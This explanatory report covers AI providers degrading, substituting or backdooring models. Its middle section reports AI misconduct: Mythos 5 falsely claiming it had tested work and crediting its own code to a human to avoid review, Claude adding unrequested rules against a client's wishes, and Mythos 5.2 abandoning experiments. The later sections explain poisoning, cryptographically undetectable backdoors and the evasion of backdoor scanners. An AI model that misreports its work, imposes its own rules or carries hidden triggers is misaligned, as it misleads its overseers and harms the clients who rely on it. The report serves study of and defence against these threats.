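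Under the new arrangement, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Programs that call the model through the standard interface receive a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has opted in to the fallback. According to Goldman, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the system.

A switch between models can be easy to miss even when the provider makes it visible. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so independent evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Switching can also affect test results substantially. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a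 safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 finished the work. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

### Disclosed limits in Fable 5.2

Five months later, Anthropic limited its models' usefulness for AI research in a different way. On 9 November 2026, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again two versions of one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the company had held back the model's progress during training in certain skills that could speed up AI development, including improving language model architectures and optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. Anthropic said the model was roughly level with its Opus 5.5 in these areas, and that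 the changes had not affected related abilities such as agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself.

A client can test for this kind of limit because it comes from training and applies to every customer. Anyone who optimises kernels can give the same jobs to both models and see whether Fable 5.2 is worth its price. In June, the quality of an answer depended on whether a classifier had flagged the request, so a client that ran a few innocuous tests would have seen the full model. Limiting a model through training also means that a student with a harmless project gets the same reduced help as a rival laboratory.

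Fable 5.2 doesn't count as a degraded model, because Anthropic disclosed its limits. Fable 5 is harder to classify, because the card had warned clients in general terms, but a client that asked for help with a training pipeline had good reason to think it was getting the model's best effort.

Disclosure also leaves clients dependent on the provider's description of what it changed. Outside testing helps only if the testers get the model that customers buy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz noted that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version is reasonable for judging the risk of Anthropic's internal use, but it does not measure how much weaker the customers' version is.

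### Resellers with the wrong model

Resellers have the clearest commercial motive for substitution. High prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions keep many people from buying models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 directly, and third parties known as shadow APIs offer them indirect access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three of these services with the official ones, examining how useful the answers were, how the models behaved on safety tests, and whether each model appeared to be the one advertised. To check the models' identities, it used fingerprints, meaning patterns of output characteristic of a particular model, not the cryptographic fingerprints used in commitments.

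The audit found widespread differences in behaviour and, at some of the addresses it tested, fingerprints consistent with false claims about the model. The differences in behaviour are weaker evidence of fraud, because a reseller that adds hidden instructions or uses different sampling settings will also change a model's behaviour. A mismatched fingerprint is harder to explain innocently, but any conclusion of fraud is still an inference from the model's outputs. Researchers have found similar mismatches among companies that host openly published models.

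Substitution also harms people who never bought from a reseller. If a scientist tests "GPT-5" through a shadow API that serves another model and publishes the results, readers will attribute that model's errors to GPT-5. *Real Money, Fake Models* also reports that independent sites now offer to test for substitution, and that some resellers advertise compliance that nobody can verify.

### Faults that Anthropic blamed on itself

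In August and September 2025, users complained for weeks that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed this to three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models, and denied that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. In April 2026, after more complaints, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed these problems to three changes in the company's programming tool.

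| Period | What changed | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August to mid-September 2025 | A routing error sent requests to servers meant for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Misconfigured servers sometimes produced very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
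| 25 August to mid-September 2025 | A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the most likely tokens | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to other models |
| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier working | Claude Code sessions resumed after more than an hour |
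| 16 to 20 April 2026 | A new instruction told the model to write less | Claude Code; one test showed a 3% drop |

The routing error began with fewer than one request in a hundred, yet about 30% of the people using Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request was misrouted was likely to have later ones misrouted too. Some clients therefore had a persistently worse model while others noticed nothing, and deliberate discrimination between clients would look the same from outside.

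Both explanations come from Anthropic, but the details make it plausible that most of these cases were accidents. One fault inserted Thai characters into English answers, which a provider trying to save money unnoticed would be unlikely to do. The lower reasoning effort in March 2026 is more ambiguous because it was deliberate. Anthropic said that it wanted to shorten long waits and that it reversed the change when users objected. Less reasoning also costs less to run, so a client could suspect that Anthropic wanted to save money. Users who knew about the change could turn the setting back up.

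Anthropic's own tests missed the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company took weeks to separate the three causes, even though it had the weights, servers and logs. A client who sees only the outputs is unlikely to be able to tell a fault from a deliberate choice by the provider.

### The sabotage claims of November 2026

In late November 2026, several users accused Claude of deliberately spoiling their work, particularly in AI research. *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, describes the main accusations. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, said that Claude models tried to sabotage AI research at every stage, and that he had written a set of instructions called "DoNotSabotage" to stop them. A Reddit user was convinced that Anthropic had built Claude to refuse to make anything that might compete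 with it.

The most specific complaint, which had little to do with frontier research, came from Jake Kozloski, the chief executive of Keeper.AI. He said that Claude had silently added rules to his company's software that ignored users' stated preferences about skin tone in a model of attraction, and that it had deliberately spoiled a model that estimated IQ. He published conversations and logs that he said showed Claude had invented its own ethical rule.

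Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He acknowledged the limits trained into Fable 5.2, but said that they reduced the model's ability and did not make it silently spoil anything. He also said that some critics were relying on the old system card for Fable 5. At least one news outlet was doing the same. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* reported the hidden limits from June as if they were still in force.

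El Observador also reports that he described the June episode as an error that Anthropic quickly corrected. That description is too favorable to the company, because Anthropic had set out the hidden limits as a policy in the system card, with reasons, before anyone complained.

Arbus blamed overcaution for much of the remaining behaviour. He said that in long tasks Claude can hold too rigidly to rules it has made up along the way, and that this also happens outside AI research and in models without the new training. The logs, as Kozloski describes them, fit this explanation at least as well as his own. They would show that the model adopted a rule and applied it against the client's wishes, but not that Anthropic had wanted it to. The damage to Keeper.AI would be much the same either way, since its software would contain rules nobody had asked for.

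Ordinary carelessness can look like sabotage too. In June, Anthropic listed shortcomings of Mythos 5, including that in some cases the model claimed to have tested work from end to end when it had not, and attributed its own code to a human to avoid a second review. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) highlights a finding from the later system card that Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. The figure alone doesn't show whether the cause was limited ability, excessive caution or a wish to obstruct.

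Some of the accusers relied on Claude's admissions. The software developer Drew Breunig replied that asking a model proves nothing, because a model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise whether or not its choices were good. When a user asks Claude why it sabotaged a project, the question assumes that it did, and Claude produces a plausible continuation of the conversation. It has no record of Anthropic's training decisions, and its account of its earlier calculations may be reconstructed from the same transcript the user can read.

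A rival company's model can audit the logs and find a bad line of code or a rule that contradicts the instructions, and a person can then check the finding. But the auditor has no access to the training data or any hidden intervention, so its opinion about intent is a guess. If the user has asked it to look for sabotage, it is also likely to interpret ambiguous mistakes as sabotage.

A controlled comparison would be more informative. The user could give Claude matched tasks, half presented as AI research and half as ordinary programming, and have someone who didn't know which was which grade the results. If Claude failed 20% of the ordinary tasks and 30% of the research tasks, the user would need about 290 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A positive result would still need interpretation, because Anthropic admits that it limited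 some research skills in Fable 5.2. The strongest evidence would be that the model did well on research tasks when their purpose was disguised but badly when it was plain.

None of the published evidence comes close to meeting this standard, so the claim that Anthropic trained Claude to sabotage its customers remains unsupported. The suspicion was understandable, since the hidden limits in June would not have left a trace in a user's logs either, and the public learned of them only because Anthropic had written them down. Breunig himself thought the company had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI.

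### The Defense Department's fear of its supplier

Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department made a more hypothetical accusation against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a supplier's products in government work. The designation followed failed contract talks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic sued in March.

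The department's lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour before or during an operation if the company decided that the military had crossed one of its red lines. They did not claim that it had already tampered with anything. Such interference would make Anthropic a malicious provider, though the company would presumably see it as a matter of principle.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public-sector business, answered in a sworn statement that the company had no such power over models already installed in the government's systems. He said it had no remote off switch or back door and could install an update only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. This arrangement is closer to a delivered model than to a hosted one. Anthropic ran the servers for Fable 5, however, and could change the model's behaviour for selected requests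 without asking anyone.

The first rulings differed. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the department's designation under a separate law, but did not finally decide whether it was valid. Neither court had to decide whether a supplier could sabotage a model that its client controls.

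Ramasamy's answer was about changes made after installation. But a developer that wanted a model to fail in certain circumstances could train the failure into the weights before installation, and would then need no access to the client's machines.

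## Sabotage planted during training

A model delivered with a backdoor can pass all of the client's tests, yet whoever knows the trigger can make it fail at will. Researchers have planted such backdoors in experiments since at least 2017, and cryptographers later proved that no practical inspection can find them in some kinds of model.

### Stickers on road signs

In the setting that Gu and colleagues studied, the client fixes the architecture, so a dishonest provider can't add a second network to detect the trigger. It has to find weights that make the agreed network respond to the trigger and still classify clean images accurately. The researchers found such weights by poisoning the training data, which means adding misleading examples to it. They pasted a trigger onto copies of the training images, gave the copies wrong labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. With handwritten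 digits, a single bright pixel in the corner worked as a trigger, and the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The main experiment in "BadNets" used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three groups: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. For each sticker, the researchers trained a detector to mistake stop signs with that sticker for speed-limit signs.

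| Detector | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A client that checked only average accuracy would probably have accepted all three backdoored detectors. Comparing them with an honest detector on each group of signs would have given the client a clue, because their accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 3.6 to 12 points lower. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored detector labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

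Clients often retrain a model for a new task, and a backdoor can survive this. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US traffic-sign detector, kept the early layers that pick out visual features, and retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model derived from a US detector without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model.

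The backdoor therefore survived in a weakened form. When the researchers amplified the parts of the US network that responded to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on Swedish signs with the trigger and to 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop in accuracy reported in their abstract matches this amplified version.

These backdoors left traces that a suspicious client might look for. The researchers found groups of neurons in the US detector that fired only when the trigger was present. For several years, other researchers proposed ways to detect backdoors from such traces and attackers found ways to suppress the traces, but neither side could prove that its methods would defeat the other's.

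### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues instead defined what makes a backdoor undetectable. Their definition compares an honest training procedure, Train, with a dishonest one, Backdoor, which returns a classifier and a secret key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell whether a model came from Train or from Backdoor.

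To make this precise, let A be any test that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Let h be a model from Train and h̃ a model from Backdoor. The definition requires that

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible

for every test A that runs in a reasonable time. Both terms depend on a security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. "Reasonable" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. If a test raises an alarm on 5% of honest models, it also does so on almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so the alarm tells the client nothing.

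A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no test that only queries the model can detect it, and white-box undetectable if it also can't be detected by tests that use the architecture, weights and training data. The bank has the weights of its loan classifier, so it needs to worry about white-box undetectable backdoors. Under either definition, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise the bank could detect the backdoor with its held-out test set.

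### A backdoor locked with a signature

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

The provider adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier h. Write an application as (w, y, σ), where w is most of its content, y is a single bit that stands for "approve" or "refuse", and σ is a block of minor digits that hardly affect its meaning. The backdoored classifier h̃ works as follows:

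- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), it gives the answer y;
- otherwise, it gives the same answer as h.

In an ordinary application, the digits in σ are arbitrary and have a negligible chance of forming a valid signature. To "clean" a customer's profile, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs w and y with its secret key, and writes the signature into σ.

If the signature scheme is secure, queries provably can't reveal the backdoor. The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and if the bank had a practical way to find such an input, it could also forge signatures. Every query the bank can come up with therefore gets the same answer from both classifiers. Reading the weights doesn't help the bank find a triggering input either, because they contain the verification key but not the signing key.

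Snoogle's customers can't learn to clean profiles themselves, however many cleaned applications they collect, because each new application needs a new signature. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. It requires that someone who has seen cleaned applications be no better at producing new ones than someone who has seen none. The definition is comparative because a classifier may have natural weaknesses that anyone can exploit.

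This theorem covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. But the guarantee holds only for black-box access. The construction does not disguise the signature check, so a bank that examines the network's structure may notice it.

The input also needs enough room for a signature, which typically takes hundreds of bits. The last three digits of a loan amount hold only about ten, so the bank's short form would probably be too small, but a photograph or a scanned payslip would have plenty of space. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification and reports that checking the signatures adds considerable computation.

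Retraining may leave the signature check unchanged. Training changes a weight only if a small adjustment to it would affect the error on the training data. None of the bank's data contains a valid signature, so in most natural versions of the construction the check always outputs "no" and its weights do not change.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction is white-box undetectable, but it works only for a special kind of model. Random Fourier features is a method in which the first layer of the network consists of random numbers that training never changes. The classifier computes

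h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here x is the application, written as a list of numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of the same length, with entries drawn at random from a bell curve, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each bᵢ is a random shift between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. A positive total might mean "approve".

Snoogle cheats only when it draws the gᵢ. It first picks a secret key k, which is a list of small changes to an application. It then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 3.5.

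Adding k to an application then shifts the angle in every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if the value inside the brackets is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is 3.5, adding k raises the value to 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Since every term in the sum changes sign, the total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. The only exceptions are applications whose total is almost exactly zero, and the theorem assumes there are none.

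Drawn this way, the gᵢ lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Anyone who knows k can easily see the layers, but to everyone else the numbers look like ordinary random draws. Telling the two apart without k is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Earlier work showed that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on this being true.

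The proof turns a backdoor detector into a way of solving the lattice problem. Suppose the bank had a program that could distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones. A codebreaker with some vectors of unknown origin could use them as the gᵢ, train a classifier as normal, and run the bank's program on it. The result would reveal whether the vectors were pancakes. If the lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, the bank's program can't exist.

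They also sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its security depends on sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly increased variation along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. The guarantee is weaker here because, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

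The random-features backdoor is much easier to copy than the signature one because its key, k, is the same for every application. A customer who compares an application before and after cleaning can find k by subtraction and start a rival service. If the customer gave k to the bank, the bank could compute ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ for every i and see that all the results were close to half-integers. The method also needs inputs that still make sense after the provider adds numbers to them, so it suits pixels and incomes better than names.

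A more serious objection is that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations at least as effective as those the key provides, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). Snoogle's tampering would still be undetectable, but it would give Snoogle no power that a skilled outsider lacked.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with two standard Python libraries for numerical work. This is good evidence that the backdoor doesn't require specialised cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, in either the weights or the outputs. This is much weaker evidence that nobody can detect the backdoor, since a cleverer test might succeed. They did not attempt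 to reproduce the argument that rules out cleverer tests by connecting detection to lattice problems.

### What this means for the bank

If Snoogle delivers a random-features classifier, the bank can't rule out a backdoor by measuring the classifier's accuracy or reading its weights, so any check of the training also has to cover the random numbers it used.

In most modern networks, by contrast, training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers would survive this, so their work doesn't prove that inspecting the weights of an ordinary deep network must fail. Still, an inspection that finds nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor, because no known method is sure to find every one.

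The results also limit what anyone can certify about a model. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer, and a classifier is robust if it has none. Suppose a training procedure always produces robust classifiers, and a certifier examines finished classifiers and approves the robust ones. If the procedure has an undetectable backdoor, the certifier must approve backdoored classifiers at almost the same rate as honest ones, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Yet every input to a backdoored classifier has an adversarial example, which anyone with the key can find.

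A certifier could avoid this mistake by refusing to approve any classifier of that kind, but it would then be useless to honest providers. The argument applies to every kind of model when the certifier relies on queries, but only to those with white-box undetectable backdoors when it reads the weights. It does not rule out certifying a model based on how the provider trained it, or disabling a backdoor without finding it.

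### Towards the networks people use

Later researchers tried to extend white-box undetectability to more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Eggen and colleagues explain that the method converts a network into a logical circuit, hides the backdoor there, and converts the circuit back into a network.

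Obfuscation of this kind is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models in this scheme must contain obfuscated circuits. A bank that ordered an ordinary network would have good reason to question these circuits.

Eggen and colleagues also describe work by Draguns and co-workers on language models with backdoors whose triggers nobody can feasibly find, even with the weights. A client might still be able to detect such a backdoor without knowing what triggers it.

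Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form of undetectability for a restricted class of deep networks, in which the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses its input. The remaining layers must not enlarge or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The provider cheats only when drawing the random matrix.

Their result limits every test, even one with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed to 100, the distance is about 0.1, so a test could do slightly better than guessing.

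This backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Someone with the key could make large changes to an approved application without moving its score much. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find pairs of very different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The provider's advantage grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m.

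Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in already trained image classifiers of common types by hiding a faint signal in the last layers and covering it with random noise. They proved that distinguishing the result from a clean classifier with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the architecture. Across all their experiments, three published detectors did little better than guessing.

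Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored classifier with a clean one that has noise in its weights, which normal training wouldn't produce. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise doesn't change a clean classifier's answers, so a detector that rejects noisy models would also reject clean ones. But the bank can tolerate rejecting some clean models, so it could refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights, if it can recognise the noise.

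The backdoored classifiers also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. If the noisy clean version gives the same answers as the original, a good test set could distinguish it from a backdoored version that had lost 8.5 points, so the experiments probably don't match the theorem's conditions exactly.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but don't prove it. A trained network already contains internal directions that separate one class from another, and their method amplifies one of these. They tested it on two common architectures with ordinary photographs and medical images. None of the five defences they tried neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

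| Backdoor | Models it covers | What it withstands | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier with large enough inputs | Any practical test that uses only queries | Theorem |
| Random features, Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks with one random hidden layer | Any practical test, even with the weights and training data | Theorem |
| Obfuscation, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Networks and language models that contain obfuscated circuits | Any practical test, even with the weights | Theorem |
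| Random compression, Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Any test at all, apart from a small advantage | Theorem, with a small demonstration |
| Signal under noise, Choudhary and colleagues | Finished image classifiers | Any practical test against a noisy clean model | Theorem, with experiments |
| Amplified direction, Eggen and colleagues | Finished image classifiers | Five defences | Conjecture, with experiments |

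Bogdanov and colleagues' bound on detection needs no unproven assumption, but the other theorems assume that certain problems are hard, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. None of them covers a language model trained in the usual way.

### How little poison is enough

The evidence for ordinary language models comes from experiments, which suggest that planting a simple backdoor takes very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

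Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

A provider controls all the training data and could add far more poison than this. But because so few poisoned documents are enough, the sabotage is easy to hide, and a single employee could carry it out. If the largest model's training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them. An auditor would have to read roughly 720,000 of them, chosen at random, to have a 50% chance of finding a poisoned one.

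When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training set.

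All these backdoors had obvious effects, and the models were small by current standards, so the experiments do not show that 250 documents could teach a large model something subtler, such as approving loans for certain applicants.

### Scanning for the trigger

Scanners try to recover the trigger from a finished model, for example by searching for a phrase that makes the model give the same suspicious answer to many innocent prompts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on backdoors, describes tests that used this approach. In some of the test models, the backdoor activated only when one phrase appeared in the operator's instructions and another in the user's message. These models were trained to ignore either phrase alone, so a scanner that found only one would detect nothing unusual.

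Language models memorise some of their training examples. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to extract those examples, looks for fragments that recur, and ranks them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner's evaluation covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner focuses on fixed triggers, has no formal guarantee, and may miss triggers that depend on context.

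*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind this scanner on a less favorable case, a backdoor triggered by users who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wasn't obsessive enough to trigger the backdoor.

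Scanning for backdoors through queries alone has also had little success. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried feeding each model's output back to it as the next prompt. This found the trigger in 10 of 142 rounds with a backdoored Qwen-3 model, but in only 1 of 190 with a backdoored Llama-3.2, fewer than the two false triggers it produced in 193 rounds with the clean version of Llama.

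Clients who have the model's weights have better options. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations and detect when it is about to misbehave. In experiments on models with planted backdoors, probes scored triggered cases higher than ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, even without information about the trigger. But a probe warns the client only when the trigger appears, so the client has to keep it running while the model is in use.

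The most successful scan computed a statistic from a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, applied it to two small language models, each with fewer than 400 million weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger.

These results don't contradict the theorems, because the scanners were tested on backdoors planted by ordinary training, without cryptographic protection. But a dishonest provider could run any published scanner before delivery and keep retraining the model until it passed. When Khilar tested eight models trained to evade the statistic, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but something else ranked first overall.

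## Collusion with rivals and between models

A competitor of the client may pay the provider to secretly weaken the client's model. Another company in the supply chain, such as the firm that sold the training data, may help the provider deceive the client. When one provider sells models to several competing firms, the models may end up acting together. Researchers have studied this mainly in pricing, where the firms can gain at their customers' expense.

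### A competitor that pays for sabotage

Suppose a rival bank pays Snoogle to make the client bank's loan classifier refuse applicants who would have repaid. If the client loses 400 good borrowers a year this way, and each loan would have earned $2,000, it loses $800,000 a year. If a quarter of those borrowers go to the rival, the rival gains $200,000 a year and will pay Snoogle no more than that. The rival would get a larger share of the refused borrowers in a town with only two banks, so this kind of sabotage is most profitable where the client has few competitors.

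If a rival bank paid Snoogle $200,000 and the chance of detection were 5%, only a potential loss of more than $4 million would deter Snoogle from cheating. But the deal would make detection more likely, because the payment would leave a record and people at the rival bank would know about it. The rival also couldn't sue if Snoogle kept the money and delivered an honest classifier. A backdoor would partly solve that problem, since the rival could have someone submit an application containing the trigger and see what the bank decides.

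Qolomany and colleagues assume a provider with this motive but cite no case of it. In the disputes and faults described earlier, nobody alleged that a competitor had paid the provider. Concern about this threat therefore rests on reasoning about incentives, though outsiders would find little evidence of a successful scheme.

### Data suppliers and auditors

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) systematically describe collusion along the supply chain. They list eight parties that could be dishonest: those who own the raw data, assemble the dataset, write the code, supply the architecture or a pre-trained model, train the model, own it, run it as a service, and query it.

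To predict whether two attackers could help each other, researchers compare what one attack changes with what the other needs. For example, membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, works better when a model has memorised unusual records. Poisoned training data can increase memorisation, so a supplier that poisons the data can help someone who later queries the model to infer membership.

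An attacker can copy a model by training a new one on its answers, which is called model extraction. Poisoning the original model should hinder this, because copies tend to miss rare cases. In a test on small photographs in 100 categories, copies agreed with a clean model on 67% of images and with a poisoned one on 40%. The poisoning also cut the original model's accuracy from 62% to 34%, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rare cases.

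Their clearest successful combination pairs model extraction with an attack that infers the make-up of the training data. The second attacker wants to know, say, whether 45% or 55% of the faces in a photo collection were male. It trains some practice models on each mix, and a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart by their outputs. With independently built practice models, the attack on a collection of celebrity photographs was right 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When the first attacker supplied practice models copied from the target, accuracy rose to 99%. For the harder choice between 47.5% and 52.5% male, it rose from 55% to 98.5%.

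A partner is useful only if it supplies something the attacker lacks. As Duddu and colleagues point out, someone who already has the weights doesn't need a copy of the model, so Snoogle, which has them, has no use for a model thief. But suppose the bank buys its training data elsewhere and makes Snoogle prove that it trained on exactly that data. Snoogle can no longer add poisoned examples, but the data supplier can. The supplier might manage a simple backdoor alone, but it can't test which poisoned examples will survive training and the bank's checks. Snoogle can run those tests and tell the supplier which examples to plant. The bank would then receive a valid proof of training for a sabotaged model.

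A supplier of base models could also help through its choice of starting weights. Duddu and colleagues mention, but do not test, attacks in which these weights lead normal training on clean data towards behaviour that the supplier has chosen. Some of these attacks only make training take longer, which would benefit a provider that bills by the hour.

Their eight roles don't include an auditor, but the same reasoning applies. An auditor that holds the bank's test set can leak it to Snoogle, which can train the classifier on the answers. A dishonest auditor acting alone could only write a false report, and the bank could expose that by having a second auditor repeat the test. But after a leak, the second auditor would get the same inflated score. The bank can protect itself by keeping some test examples secret from the auditors as well as from Snoogle.

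The evidence for this is still thin. Duddu and colleagues found 40 earlier papers on such combinations and tested five new predictions. The results broadly supported their method, which they describe as a heuristic based on correlations. In each experiment, a single research team played both attackers, so the results can't show whether separate companies would trust each other enough to cooperate.

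### A vendor shared by competing firms

Petrol stations, hotels and landlords often pay an outside company for an algorithm that recommends prices. The vendor trains the algorithm on data from its clients, some of whom compete with one another. In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (2026), the economist Joseph Harrington describes three ways this can cause harm: the vendor and its clients may agree to fix prices, they may exchange information in a way that weakens competition, or the vendor may cause harm without the clients' request or knowledge.

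Harrington modelled a vendor acting alone in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022). The vendor designs an algorithm that adjusts prices to current demand and offers it to two competing firms for a fixed fee. Each firm decides whether to buy, and then both set their prices. The vendor earns money by selling algorithms, so it has to consider how its algorithm will perform if both firms use it.

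Such a vendor makes prices vary more with demand rather than raising the average price. If the algorithm raised the average price, a firm could do well by refusing it and undercutting a rival that used it, which would make the algorithm harder to sell. Varying prices more with demand raises profits when both firms buy, without making it more attractive to refuse.

Suppose, for example, that each firm's daily sales are

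a − 2p + r,

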